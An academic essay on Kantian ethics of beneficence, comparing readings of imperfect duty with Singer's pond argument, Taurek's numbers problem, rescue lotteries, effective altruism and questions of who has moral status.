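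Kant's remark about exceptions is the obvious difficulty for Hill. He and Mary Gregor have suggested that Kant meant to forbid abandoning the maxim altogether, not skipping an opportunity to act on it. Baron and Fahmy find this implausible, because Kant is explaining how much freedom people have after adopting the maxim, and because an exception to a rule normally leaves the rule in place. They seem right about the sentence. But Hill can also appeal to the *Groundwork*, where Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in favour of inclination, which implies that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions. Baron and Fahmy set that definition aside because Kant called it provisional. In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin (2025) defends the lenient reading and objects to dismissing the *Groundwork* so casually, since Kant presents the universal-law test there as the canon of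 moral judgement.

On the strict, or rigorist, reading, a person may pass up a chance to help only to fulfil another duty. Jens Timmermann defends a version of this view, on which inclinations give us no reason to act against an imperfect duty whenever it applies. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, point out that people would then have to spend almost all their time helping others or improving themselves.

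Kant probably did not want that. He warned against the "fantastically virtuous" person who treats nothing as morally indifferent, not even the choice between fish and meat (6:409). Vogt thinks this person has misunderstood virtue rather than become too virtuous, which Kant considered as impossible as making a circle too round. Timmermann could accept that and reply that choosing dinner is trivial, whereas spending £150 during a famine is not. Baron and Fahmy also make a better argument against him. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tells people to strive for moral perfection with all their might, but says nothing so strong about the happiness of others. In the *Groundwork* he does tell everyone to further other people's ends as far as they can, but in the later book he speaks of "doing more or doing less".

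Baron and Fahmy also show that the strict reading need not be as harsh as it sounds. If the man takes up the cello to develop a talent, he is acting on a duty to himself, and he doesn't have to prove that the lessons do as much good as the grain he could have bought. Talking with friends can count too, since Kant recognized a duty of friendship. Kant also thought people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, because misery and want tempt them to do wrong. A serious loss of happiness might therefore excuse the man from giving, but if the loss of any small pleasure did too, nothing would remain of the strict reading. With these allowances, the strict reading differs from Hill's mainly in requiring a better reason for not helping than not wanting to.

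### Limits from other duties, or from the duty itself

Vogt thinks interpreters have spent too long trying to work out how much latitude a single duty allows. Kant presented a system of duties that limit one another, so she asks what else the man has to do. Most of these other duties make his life harder. For example, he must respect the people he helps and avoid humiliating them, which takes more care than sending money. But his duty to cultivate his own abilities limits how much he must do for others. Kant tells people to consider what sort of life they would like to lead and to develop the powers it requires, whether in trade or in scholarship (6:445). Someone who gave everything to the poor and learned nothing would therefore have neglected part of his duty rather than gone beyond it.

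Vogt admits that hardly anyone now believes in a duty to develop one's talents, so contemporary Kantians may not be able to use Kant's clearest limit on beneficence. Formosa and Sticker also report Sticker and van Ackeren's objection that a duty to improve oneself is not stringent enough to outweigh someone else's life. Sticker and van Ackeren add that people's strict duties to their families require only a minimum and leave them plenty to spare. The man, for example, still has £450 after paying for the carer and £150 for lessons, and no other duty seems to require him to spend it. There is also something comic about a man who is allowed to enjoy the cello only because he owes it to himself to improve. Bernard Williams mocked such duties as an attempt to "launder the currency of desire".

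Formosa and Sticker try to avoid both problems by finding the limit within beneficence itself. They make four claims about Kant's view:

1. People may be beneficent to themselves for the same reason that they must be beneficent to others.
2. They may give priority to their own ends.
3. It is more virtuous to help others more.
4. It is a vice to be indifferent to others.

They base the permission to pursue one's own ends on Kant's point that a law that left out the agent would not cover everyone. The man's ends, like anyone else's, belong to the kingdom of ends, so he isn't making an exception to morality when he takes up the cello. He has no duty to play and can stop whenever he likes.

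If that were all, he would be one person among more than seven billion whose ends matter, and he would have to give nearly everything away. Formosa and Sticker's reading therefore depends on the priority of his own ends. They support this priority with Kant's remark that I am closest to myself "even in accordance with duty". Vogt finds the remark puzzling and not fully integrated into the rest of Kant's ethics. She thinks it echoes the Stoic picture of circles of closeness around each person. The Stoics wanted people to overcome these circles, but Cicero used them as a reason to do more for those in the inner ones. Kant makes the remark while setting up a difficulty, but he does not withdraw it in his solution, since he goes on to say that people may help in different degrees. The passage therefore gives Formosa and Sticker enough support for a permission to put oneself first, but it does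 not establish how much priority one may give oneself.

Above the minimum, Formosa and Sticker's version of the duty is a matter of degree. Someone who gives £500 is more virtuous than someone who gives £50, other things being equal, but they deny that people must become as virtuous as they can. Kant does demand that people strive for moral perfection with all their might, but on Vogt's reading this demand concerns their motives and does not settle how much they must do for others. To avoid the vice of indifference, a person must count everyone's permissible ends as relevant when deliberating, and must help some people on some occasions. Kant describes the interest that people must take in humanity at large as very slight, a matter of being "only not indifferent". Formosa and Sticker think that even this requires some real sacrifice in a world full of people whom one could easily save.

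### Singer's pond

Peter Singer's article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) is the usual source of the worry that all these readings ask too little. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin his clothes, but obviously he ought to do it. His argument about famine runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
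2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. By giving to famine relief, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. We ought therefore to give to famine relief.

Singer denies that it matters in itself how far away the victims are, or how many other people could help and don't.

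Although Singer is a utilitarian, these premises do not mention maximizing, and Formosa and Sticker note that he meant them to be acceptable to non-consequentialists. The premises require us to prevent bad things, but do not require us to produce pleasures for people who are already comfortable. They also do not require adding up benefits or harms across people, since we can compare one person's ruined clothes with one child's life. Because Singer leaves "comparable moral importance" undefined, a Kantian can say that using someone merely as a means is a sacrifice of at least comparable importance to several deaths, so the argument gives the bystander on the footbridge no reason to push the stranger.

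The argument becomes extremely demanding because it applies repeatedly. Once the man has given £100, it applies to the next £100, and he may stop only when giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to what the gift would prevent. Singer also offered a weaker principle, on which we must prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this principle would require most people to give away their holiday money, unless holidays are morally significant.

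A Kantian who wants to resist the argument must reject the second premise, since nobody will deny that starvation is bad or that relief can help. One could reject it by saying that beneficence is an imperfect duty, so that nobody has to help any particular person, but this implies that nobody has to help the child in the pond either. Hooker objects that this view leaves too much room for arbitrary choice.

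Formosa and Sticker reply that most people who walked past the pond would show vicious indifference, and would therefore act wrongly. But they think it might not be a vice for a committed humanitarian to walk past on her first day off in years. They are harder on a man who saves a child on Monday and leaves another on Tuesday because he has already got his clothes wet that week. They admit that they cannot condemn every failure to rescue, and accept this so that their theory doesn't demand too much.

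That conclusion seems too hard to accept, and their own account gives them a way to avoid it. If the child's ends count in the humanitarian's deliberation, it is hard to imagine what she could weigh against them. Her years of good work show that she is not indifferent, but they don't give her a reason to leave this child to drown.

Pinheiro Walla (2015), in *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness*, argues more convincingly that in such circumstances "latitude shrinks away". Normally the agent can choose among many ways to serve the happiness of others. At the pond, rescue is the only way of acting on the maxim that will help this child, and it threatens none of the agent's true needs. The duty remains imperfect, but only one act will now fulfil it. Barbara Herman instead recognizes a separate and more stringent duty of mutual aid for emergencies. Formosa and Sticker object that her duty might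 be as demanding as Singer's principle, because a famine is an emergency too. The dispute continues, and Hope (2026), in *In Defense of (Kantian) Imperfect Duty*, argues that the usual objection to Kant, that he wrongly classified some duties of aid as imperfect, fails.

If latitude shrinks at the pond, Singer can ask why it doesn't shrink in the famine. Distance alone is a poor answer for a Kantian, since a starving stranger is as much an end in herself as a drowning child. But at the pond the man faces one child and a task he can finish. In the famine he can choose among many people and several ways of helping, and however much he gives, there will be someone else to save. If he had to respond to every chance to help as he must at the pond, he could never pursue any end of his own, which Kant's universal law of beneficence was supposed to leave him room to do.

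So a Kantian can refuse the demand to keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to a life. Singer's weaker conclusion is much harder to refuse. The man would barely notice losing some of his thousand pounds, and if he still sent nothing month after month, he could not plausibly claim to have made the happiness of others his end.

### What justice requires first

Onora O'Neill thinks that a Kantian should begin with justice rather than generosity. In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (2004), she bases the duties of justice and beneficence on the Formula of Humanity. Justice forbids acting on any maxim that uses people merely as means, which she understands as involving them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. Beneficence requires acting on *some* maxims that further other people's ends. Although a person can refrain from deceiving anyone,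 beneficence has to be selective, because people want too many things for anyone to further all of them and some of their aims conflict.

O'Neill holds that duties of justice are strict even towards people on the other side of the world. In a famine, nobody may cheat a rationing scheme, hoard food or exploit other people's desperation to make a fortune. Traders wronged people when they "bought" land for trinkets from communities that had no idea of exclusive property, even if later generations benefited. Aid officials may not force people to accept sterilization in return for food. A company may be coercing a poor country when it presses for exemption from tax, though O'Neill concedes that it is often very hard to tell when tough bargaining becomes coercion. People who commit such injustices are not excused because they were only doing their jobs.

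None of this obviously applies to the man with the thousand pounds, who has never exploited anybody in the famine region as far as he knows. O'Neill says that Kantians who avoid injustice do nothing wrong, and that they fulfil their whole duty if they also lead reasonably beneficent lives. She allows that a conscientious Kantian could, it seems, help people nearer home instead of the starving. But she argues that famine relief must rank very high among duties of beneficence, because the point of beneficence is to support people's ability to pursue ends, and hunger prevents them from pursuing any. Buying a racquet to play with a friend who loves tennis would be nice, but putting people in a position to plan their lives is more important. She doesn't say how often a person may still put the friend first.

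Kant remarks that the rich mostly owe their wealth to unjust government (6:454). If the man's thousand pounds is partly the proceeds of injustice, some of it may belong to the people he was thinking of helping. He would then owe it to them as a matter of justice, and neither latitude nor his mother's taxis would justify withholding it. Baron and Fahmy take Kant to be hinting that much of what affluent people do for the poor is justice rather than beneficence.

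Vogt is more cautious. She observes that Kant treats these thoughts as casuistry, which he distinguishes from moral science, partly because they depend on how people came by their money. In the same passage, Kant asks whether a landowner who takes away a serf's freedom and then looks after him can call himself a benefactor. The landowner is part of the institution that creates the need. To extend the point to a distant famine, one would have to show that the man is similarly involved, for example that he profits from trade rules that keep the region poor. Thomas Pogge argues that people who uphold and benefit from unjust structures have stringent duties to the victims. If Pogge is right about the facts, the famine differs morally from Singer's pond, where the child fell in by accident, and the man has a stronger duty to the famine victims than Singer's argument implies.

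### The thousand pounds

None of these philosophers discusses the man's budget, but if he came by his money fairly, their views imply roughly the following.

| View | His mother | The famine | The cello and the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Pays for the carer if sons have a special duty to do so | Gives something, at times he chooses | Spends the rest as he likes |
| Strict reading | Pays for the carer, and perhaps the taxis as part of love for a parent | Gives whatever no other duty claims | Pays for them only if they serve a duty, such as developing a talent |
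| Vogt | Pays for the carer | Gives regularly, as far as his other duties leave room | Has a duty to develop some talent, which the lessons could fulfil |
| Formosa and Sticker | May put her first | Gives enough not to be indifferent, and is more virtuous if he gives more | May put his own ends before those of strangers |
| O'Neill | Must try to provide for her if she depends on him | Gives famine relief a very high place in a reasonably beneficent life | May pay for them within such a life |
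| Act consequentialism | Pays only where the money does more good than it would elsewhere | Probably gives nearly everything | Pays only for what keeps him fit to earn and give |

The act consequentialist has some reasons to favour hiring the carer. The man knows what his mother needs, nobody else will pay, and he might break down if he left her to struggle. But these reasons count only because of their effects, and they would be outweighed if the £400 would do more good in the famine, which depends partly on how much relief it buys. The consequentialist also wouldn't limit the man's giving to £1,000. On this view, the money "to spare" is whatever would do more good elsewhere, so the man must also ask whether he could move to a cheaper flat. The Kantian views all assume that part of his income is already his to live on.

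The famine victims might complain that the Kantian views are unfair to them. Lange describes a general form of this complaint, the distributive objection. Suppose three people owe one another ordinary duties, and then two of them become friends. Besides enjoying the friendship, each friend now has a special claim on the other's help. The third person, who may be lonelier and poorer, loses out whenever the friends cannot help everybody.

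One reply is that special duties are additional, so the friends owe more to each other without owing less to the third. That works for someone who can give more in total, but not for the man, because he can't send abroad the money he gives the carer. A Kantian would do better to admit the loss and limit the priority that causes it. The mother urgently needs a carer, and the responsibility falls mainly on her son. People in the famine could recognize that as a reason, since many of them are also looking after their parents. Her bridge club gives him a much weaker reason, and people in the famine could fairly object if paying for her taxis left nothing for them.

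### Whether impartial duty leaves room for love

If the man pays for the carer, his mother might be grateful and still dislike his reason. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued that Kant's ethics is too impartial for love and friendship, even where it permits what a loving person would do. Williams discusses a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". Williams believed that people who must always step back from their attachments and projects lose touch with most of what gives them reason to live. Stocker called it "moral schizophrenia" when people's motives do not match what they think valuable.

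Alegría Fuentes (2021), in *Can a Kantian be partial to his loved ones?*, illustrates the complaint with an example from Railton. Helen has kept her friend Lisa company through a long depression. She tells Lisa there is no need for thanks, because Lisa deserves it after all she has done, because they promised to be there for each other, and because that is what friends are for. None of this is untrue or unkind, but Helen sounds as though she were repaying a debt. Friedrich Schiller joked about the same worry in Kant's lifetime. In his joke, a man who likes helping his friends fears that he isn't virtuous, and is advised to try to despise them and then do his duty with aversion.

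Schiller's joke is unfair to Kant, who said that duty done without pleasure, as mere drudgery, has no inner worth for the person doing it (6:484). He also defined friendship as a union of two people through equal mutual love and respect. Alegría Fuentes concludes that Kant requires impartiality in judgement and allows partiality in feeling and action. Kant objected only to making feelings the final test of what to do, because some feelings are bad and others are absent when people need them, as when a father feels nothing for his baby but still has to get up at night.

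Barbara Herman answers Williams by denying that a good Kantian must stop to deliberate. She argues that most moral judgement is routine, and that people need to work out what to do only when something is unclear. The husband can dive in without considering whether it is permissible. But there are things he would not do to save his wife, such as throwing a child out of a lifeboat to make room for her. If he would do even that, he thinks too little. We want husbands to love their wives in a way that rules this out, and a man who loves like this is already acting within moral limits, whether or not he thinks about them. This seems a good answer to the charge about motives.

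Marcia Baron goes further and allows partiality itself to be the motive. A man can honour his mother because she is his mother, as long as there are good reasons for a general principle that people honour their parents. Impartiality matters only when we assess the principle. This is first-order partiality with a second-order justification, as in the family rule that members of the kingdom of ends could accept.

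Alegría Fuentes concedes that Kantian reasoning seems to lack the genuine partiality that philosophers of love and care describe, and she cites Kwame Anthony Appiah's remark that a man doesn't value his wife because he values wives in general and this one happens to be his. But a Kantian can agree with Appiah, because the general principle explains why the husband may act on his love and doesn't have to explain what he loves about her.

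Alegría Fuentes is less convincing about a swimmer who finds a friend and a stranger drowning. She says that he doesn't abandon the stranger by saving his friend first, because he can shout to other bathers for help. But if the beach is empty, the stranger will die, and the swimmer must be able to say that he was still permitted to choose his friend. He might have to say this to the stranger's family, who could ask why their son mattered less. He could answer that their son didn't matter less, and that anyone in his place could have saved his own friend first.

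The man with the thousand pounds is in much the same position. His mother doesn't need to be told that all sons may put a sick parent first, but someone in the famine could reasonably ask why £400 went to her carer. That person might well accept that all sons may do this, if the man were also sending a decent part of the other £600.

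## Whether equal concern requires helping the greater number

Once the man with the thousand pounds has decided how much to send abroad, he has to choose an agency. It seems obvious that he should prefer one that would save more lives with his money. But the natural reason for this, that more lives make a larger total, depends on aggregation, the adding up of different people's gains and losses. A Kantian who refused to let five lives outweigh one on the footbridge can't rely on aggregation here without justifying it.

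The footbridge case tests more than aggregation, because the bystander would also be using a man as a means. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrows a case from Philippa Foot that avoids this problem. Six strangers will die without a drug, and the rescuer owns only a small supply. David needs all of it to survive, while each of the other five needs a fifth. None of the six has a prior claim to the drug.

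Consequentialists argue that we should treat the five because each death is equally bad, so five deaths are worse than one. They hold that someone who can prevent only one of two bad outcomes ought to prevent the worse one.

Rawls objected that this kind of adding neglects the distinction between persons. He thought that utilitarians, including Sidgwick, apply a way of reasoning that suits a single life to a whole society. But in the drug case the objection applies whether the rescuer treats David or the five, because anyone left untreated gets nothing in return for dying. Rawls's point counts against one justification for saving the five, but it does not show that saving them is wrong, or what else the rescuer should do.

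### "Worse for whom?"

Taurek argues that the rescuer has no duty to save the five. He first supposes that the drug belongs to David. Hardly anyone thinks David must give it up and die for five strangers. If the strangers told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" That outcome would be worse for each of them and better for him, and Taurek doubts that "worse" means much here unless it means worse for someone.

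Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to a friend of David's. If David may prefer his own survival, Taurek sees no reason why someone who cares about David may not prefer it too. The friend could hardly tell the five that he would have been obliged to save them if he hadn't happened to like David more. An army doctor with medicine for five soldiers could not use that excuse, because he really is obliged to treat them. Taurek concludes that nobody who owned the drug would be obliged to save the five, unless they had a special claim on the owner.

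If the rescuer has no favourite, Taurek would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. This gives each of the six an equal chance, and seems to him to express equal concern best. He would do the same with fifty people on one side. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about people because each of them cares about what happens to him or her. He writes, "It is the loss to the individual that matters to me," and in his view none of the five loses more because four others die too.

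Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it allows David to save himself but does not extend to everyone else. Suppose a man could save a stranger's life only by losing his own arm. Many people think he may refuse. By Taurek's reasoning, a third person who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without any loss to himself, may then choose the arm. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit doubts that many others will. Parfit also explains why people may save someone they love, which is that losing that person would be a terrible loss to them. He expects most people to think that merely liking someone does not excuse the same choice.

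That seems a decisive answer to the argument from David's own choice, but it does not yet show that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek says, correctly, that minor headaches in many people do not add up to anyone's having a migraine, but Parfit points out that nobody who adds up suffering believes they do. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one. There is also more suffering if fifty people have one headache each, even though no one feels all of it, and the question is whether this greater total matters more.

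People often resist counting numbers because they don't want a crowd's headaches to outweigh one person's agony. Parfit suspects that this reluctance is really concern for whoever is worst off. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. Here the single person would not end up worse off than the others, and it is much less tempting to say that the numbers are irrelevant. He adds that someone could refuse to trade one great harm against many small ones and still count numbers when the harms are equal. So saving five people rather than one does not commit the rescuer to letting enough headaches outweigh a life.

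### Whether more must count for more

Parfit ends by claiming that equality supports saving the greater number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek had claimed that it supports flipping a coin. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality supports neither view over the other. If the six people voted on who should get the drug, the five would win under majority rule. Under a unanimity rule, no option beats another unless everybody prefers it, so David could block the five and any one of them could block him. Taurek's view works like the unanimity rule. Under both rules, any two voters could swap votes without changing the result, so neither rule gives anyone special influence. Giving people equal weight therefore doesn't settle whether to add up their needs.

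Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show that equal concern requires helping the greater number without adding up people's claims. Suppose only David and one other person need the drug. Their claims balance, and the rescuer might as well toss a coin. Then a third person arrives who could share the other person's dose. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, he does exactly what he would have done without her. Kamm and Scanlon think this fails to give her the same significance as the other two, and that her claim ought to break the tie.

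Scanlon's tie-breaking argument is more attractive than appealing to a total, since the rescuer never has to think of a quantity of life that is greater on one side. Critics such as Michael Otsuka understandably doubt that Scanlon can avoid aggregation, because David's claim matches that of either of the others alone and loses only to the two together. Muñoz objects that a fair procedure need not let every new claim break a tie, as the unanimity rule shows. Taurek could add that the rescuer hasn't ignored the newcomer, because he must treat her if the coin favours her side. Even so, she can complain that her presence hasn't improved her side's odds, as one might have expected it to, and the voting analogy doesn't answer that complaint.

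Kamm's other argument does compare outcomes. With Al on one side and Bob and Cait on the other, it goes as follows:

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody.
2. Saving only Bob and saving only Al are equally good.
3. If two outcomes are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other.
4. Saving Bob and Cait is therefore better than saving Al.

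Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second premise. Al's death and Bob's may be on a par, meaning that neither is worse but each is bad in a different way, one for Al and one for Bob. Things on a par are not interchangeable, so a third outcome can be better than one of them without being better than the other. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) accepts on Taurek's behalf the drawback that "better than" is then no longer transitive. A Kantian who believes that persons have dignity and no equivalent has an independent reason to accept it too. Kamm's second argument is therefore weak against Kantians, whatever its force against others.

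### Tossing a coin or drawing a name

The argument about the newcomer also supports a procedure that Kamm and Scanlon did not intend. Jens Timmermann describes it in *The individualist lottery* (2004). The rescuer draws one of the six names and sets out to save that person. If that person is one of the five, the rescuer has enough of the drug for the other four and must treat them too. Each newcomer makes a difference by adding a name to the draw.

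A coin toss saves five people half the time and one person the other half, for an average of three. Timmermann's draw saves five people with a probability of 5/6 and one with a probability of 1/6, for an average of about 4.33.

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Draw one of six names | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 |

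If we can save either David or fifty other people, tossing a coin saves 25.5 people on average, while drawing one person's name at random and saving that person's group saves about 49. However large the other group is, the draw falls short of always saving the larger group by less than one life on average. The coin's shortfall keeps growing with the size of the group, which makes it very hard to believe that tossing a coin shows equal concern for the fifty.

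Timmermann's draw also has problems. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, notes that one could equally draw the name of a person to abandon, which would give the smaller group the better odds. Timmermann can probably answer that a duty to rescue is a reason to pick someone to rescue. A case from Gerard Vong is harder to answer. A rescuer can save the first 500 of a thousand people, the last 500, or any two people. He draws a name, then draws again among those he could still save with that person. If the second name comes from the other half, he can save only those two, and the chance of this is slightly more than a half. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, reply that Vong's own lottery does as badly when the rescuer can save any three, and that every lottery that gives each person equal influence will sometimes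 have this result. This reply defends Timmermann against Vong, but it makes lotteries in general look less attractive.

Walden doubts that the rescuer needs another lottery. If the rescuer knows nothing about the six except the numbers, it is already a matter of chance which of them needs the large dose. Each has a 5/6 chance of being among the five, and so a 5/6 chance of treatment under a policy of treating the five. On the same assumption, the coin gives each person a 1/2 chance and Timmermann's draw gives each 13/18, or about 0.72.

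Taurek considers a coastguard captain who can evacuate only one end of a volcanic island. He concedes that if the islanders paid for the ship before knowing where they would be, all of them could have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group, since it gave each of them the best chance. But he points out that this reasoning fails if most of them live in the north and a few always live in the south, because the southerners would be paying for a ship that would never come for them. Parfit's solution is that the northerners should pay the southerners' share. This makes the payment fair, but the southerners still would not be rescued.

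### A Kantian reason to save the five

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, looks for a reason to save the larger group without treating two lives as worth more than one. In his first case, Sam is wading towards a drowning toddler, Chris, who has smiled at her, when a lifeguard calls to tell her that she could instead save two toddlers in a nearby pond. Tenenbaum thinks she may carry on because persons have dignity, so the supposed greater value of two lives does not defeat her reason to save Chris. But he thinks she should have gone to the two if she had known about both ponds before setting out.

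He explains the difference with an example adapted from Caspar Hare. A woman's house is on fire, and the firefighters can save either her Fabergé egg or her wedding album. She treasures each for its own reasons, and an extra $100 with one of them would not decide the matter. Now suppose the egg and the album are in identical boxes, she has forgotten which is which, and there is a $100 note beside the second box. She should ask for the second box because, as far as she can tell, it offers everything the first one does plus $100.

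Tenenbaum argues that a rescuer who knows nothing about the strangers is in the same position. He cannot act on a reason to save David in particular. He can only choose between saving someone and saving someone plus four more people. The second option includes everything in the first, so he should take it, just as he should save a second person whenever he can do so without further sacrifice. He doesn't have to decide that five people outweigh one. The argument also doesn't permit the bystander to push anyone off a footbridge, since treating a person merely as a means is wrong whoever the person is.

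This is the most promising route for a Kantian, but it depends heavily on what the rescuer knows. Tenenbaum says that something like Sam's engagement with Chris gives a rescuer a reason to save that person in particular, but that a passing glimpse does not. He admits that he cannot say precisely where the line falls. Suppose a nurse with the drug has looked after all six patients for a week. She has a reason to save each of them in particular, so on his view she apparently may give David the whole supply, while a courier who had never met them would have to treat the five. It would be strange if getting to know her patients released her from a duty to most of them. A Kantian might do better to use Tenenbaum's argument when the patients are strangers and Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument in cases like the nurse's. Tenenbaum also leaves open what Sam should do if she could save millions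 by leaving Chris.

### Effective means and the most good

Giving to charity mostly resembles the courier's choice. The donor does not know the people his money will reach, or which of them would have died without it.

Kant gives another reason to care about results. He holds in the *Groundwork* (4:417) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in their power, so far as reason governs them. If the man has made other people's happiness his end, he can't be content with an agency that he knows achieves nothing, because he would be wishing people well without helping them. He also can't be indifferent to the evidence, since he needs it to know whether he is pursuing his end at all.

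Someone who makes the happiness of others an end does not thereby have to choose whatever does the most good. Willing an end requires willing the indispensable means to it, and the most productive means is rarely indispensable. Someone who wills to learn Italian has to study, but need not take the fastest course in the country. If two courses require the same money and effort, she would need some reason to choose the worse one, though having a friend in the class might be enough. The most productive means becomes indispensable only for someone whose end was already to produce the greatest total. Kant's duty of beneficence sets a different end, the happiness of others, so the principle about means cannot turn it into a duty to maximize. Bader suggests a reason for Kantians to welcome this conclusion. He argues that if beneficence rested on a value that people had to promote, they could never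 act from self-love when they had an opportunity to do good.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Tenenbaum imagines two charities, "Against Malaria" and "Somewhat Against Malaria". They do the same kind of work, but the first saves many more people for the same money. A donor with no connection to either seems to have a decisive reason to choose the first. His argument about strangers explains this, since the first charity offers the donor everything the second does and also saves more lives. Kamm and Scanlon would presumably agree, because the additional people have claims as strong as the others'.

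The reason weakens when the charities have different aims. Tenenbaum thinks a donor may do no wrong in supporting refugees even if the same money would go further against malaria, or in supporting a less efficient malaria charity because he is committed to people in the region where it works. An effective altruist who wants to do the most good has to compare these charities too. The Kantian donor may have a reason to help refugees that does not apply to the malaria charity, so he need not choose the malaria charity because it gets better results. But this permission covers only donors with actual commitments, not someone who has none and picks the refugees only to avoid thinking about the figures.

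Cost-effectiveness also raises a worry of Taurek's. He imagines islanders, in no danger themselves, who send their ship to a poorer island and always call first at the crowded northern port, leaving the southerners until later. Similarly, a charity that always goes where lives are cheapest to save may never reach remote villages, and the villagers can foresee this. Kant's lawmakers, however, do not know where they live. They could accept a policy of saving more people because it gives each of them the best chance and, unlike a law that permits pushing, uses nobody as a means. But the villagers would still never get any help under this policy, so the lawmakers have some reason to set aside part of the budget for people who are expensive to reach, even though this would save fewer lives.

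Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, argues that Kantian ethics captures the all-encompassing concern for human beings that drives effective altruism, and that maximizing is a separate, utilitarian idea. He is right about the concern. A Kantian can also accept much of the movement's practical advice, such as checking whether a programme works and choosing the better of two similar ones. But a Kantian can't accept that the largest total benefit must decide every choice of whom to help. A man may send his malaria donation wherever it saves the most strangers without having to justify paying for his mother's carer by the same calculation.

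## Who counts as an end in itself

Kant and utilitarians both ask a donor to be impartial, but they disagree about who is included. A donor comparing malaria charities usually assumes that only human lives count. Suppose the same money would spare several thousand hens a life in cages. A utilitarian would want to know how much the hens suffer. Kant would have said that the donor owes the hens nothing, because they are not rational beings.

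Kant's impartiality covers every rational being, while utilitarian impartiality covers every being that can suffer or enjoy its life. Early in his career, Kant wrote about rational creatures on Jupiter and Saturn. Robert Louden, in his 2025 review of Huaping Lu-Adler's book *Kant, Race, and Racism*, remarks that what the *Groundwork* says about ends in themselves applies to these creatures too. Thorpe, in *Kant, Guyer, and Tomasello on the Capacity to Recognize the Humanity of Others*, observes that Kantians have written a lot about how to treat those who matter morally, but far less about who or what matters.

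Kant excludes animals such as hens because he did not think that consciousness or the capacity to feel pain gives a being moral status. A utilitarian might exclude an imagined visitor from Saturn who reasons, keeps promises and builds observatories but feels neither pleasure nor pain. If only feelings count, nobody can harm this visitor, and destroying the observatory would be wrong only if someone else minded. A utilitarian who counts what beings rationally want, as Hare did, can include the visitor.

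The two sides also accuse each other of caring about the wrong thing. Utilitarians point out that a burn hurts just as much if the victim can't reason. Kantians reply that utilitarians care about pleasures and pains and treat the beings who have them as mere containers. This objection applies to anyone who thinks we could make up for killing one contented animal by breeding another, but not to utilitarians who think pain matters because it is bad for whoever feels it.

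Peter Singer calls it speciesism to give a being's interests less weight because of its species. According to Sierra Vélez (2020), in *The Dignity of Persons*, the charge rests on the premises that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics rather than its group's, and that the characteristic that matters is sentience. Strictly speaking, Kant isn't a speciesist, because a pig that could reason would count as an end in itself. The charge is more damaging to people who exclude animals for lacking reason but include every human being, since some human beings cannot reason either.

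### Human beings who cannot reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant bases moral status on the capacity or disposition to make and follow moral principles. Everyone with this capacity has the same moral status, however little they develop or use it. That includes people in a coma, nearly all infants, and virtually everyone with Down syndrome or autism. But Kant's view seems to exclude infants born without most of the brain, people in a persistent vegetative state, and others with the most severe cognitive disabilities, though there is little or no evidence that he ever thought about them.

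Ruth, a hypothetical woman of thirty, cannot speak or follow a rule and never will, but she laughs when her sister sings and cries when someone handles her roughly. Some Kantians, including Allen Wood, accept that people like Ruth lack the basic status that the rest of us share. They argue that we still have duties *regarding* her, though not *to* her, because treating her humanely improves how we treat other people and caring for her is a kindness to her family. They add that we should give every human being the benefit of the doubt, since it is hard to be certain that anyone entirely lacks the relevant capacity.

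This view is consistent, but it gives the wrong reasons. On this view, a carer who slaps Ruth may wrong her sister and coarsen himself, but he does not wrong Ruth. If she had no family and the carer was gentle with everyone else, the view would give little reason to object to the slap. The appeal to caution is better, but it works only as long as we remain in doubt.

Patrick Kain instead argues that on Kant's own theories of biology and psychology, all human beings necessarily have what moral personhood requires. Kant does often say that *every* human being is an end in itself. On this view, Ruth has the same moral nature as her sister, but something has prevented it from developing. To accept this argument, we have to accept Kant's biology and psychology as well as his ethics. And if Ruth can have a moral nature that never shows itself, it is hard to see how we know that hens don't have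 one too. If we answer that hens belong to a different species, we are open to Singer's charge again.

In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) defends a related thought without Kant's biology. She objects to treating infants and people with dementia as distinct kinds of being, since an infant is a being at a certain stage of life and a person with dementia is one who should function rationally but can't. She thinks moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life, not to the subject at a particular moment. This is persuasive about infants and dementia but less helpful for Ruth, who has never been rational. We can say that she "should" be able to reason in the sense that a heart should pump, but it isn't obvious why that should give her moral status.

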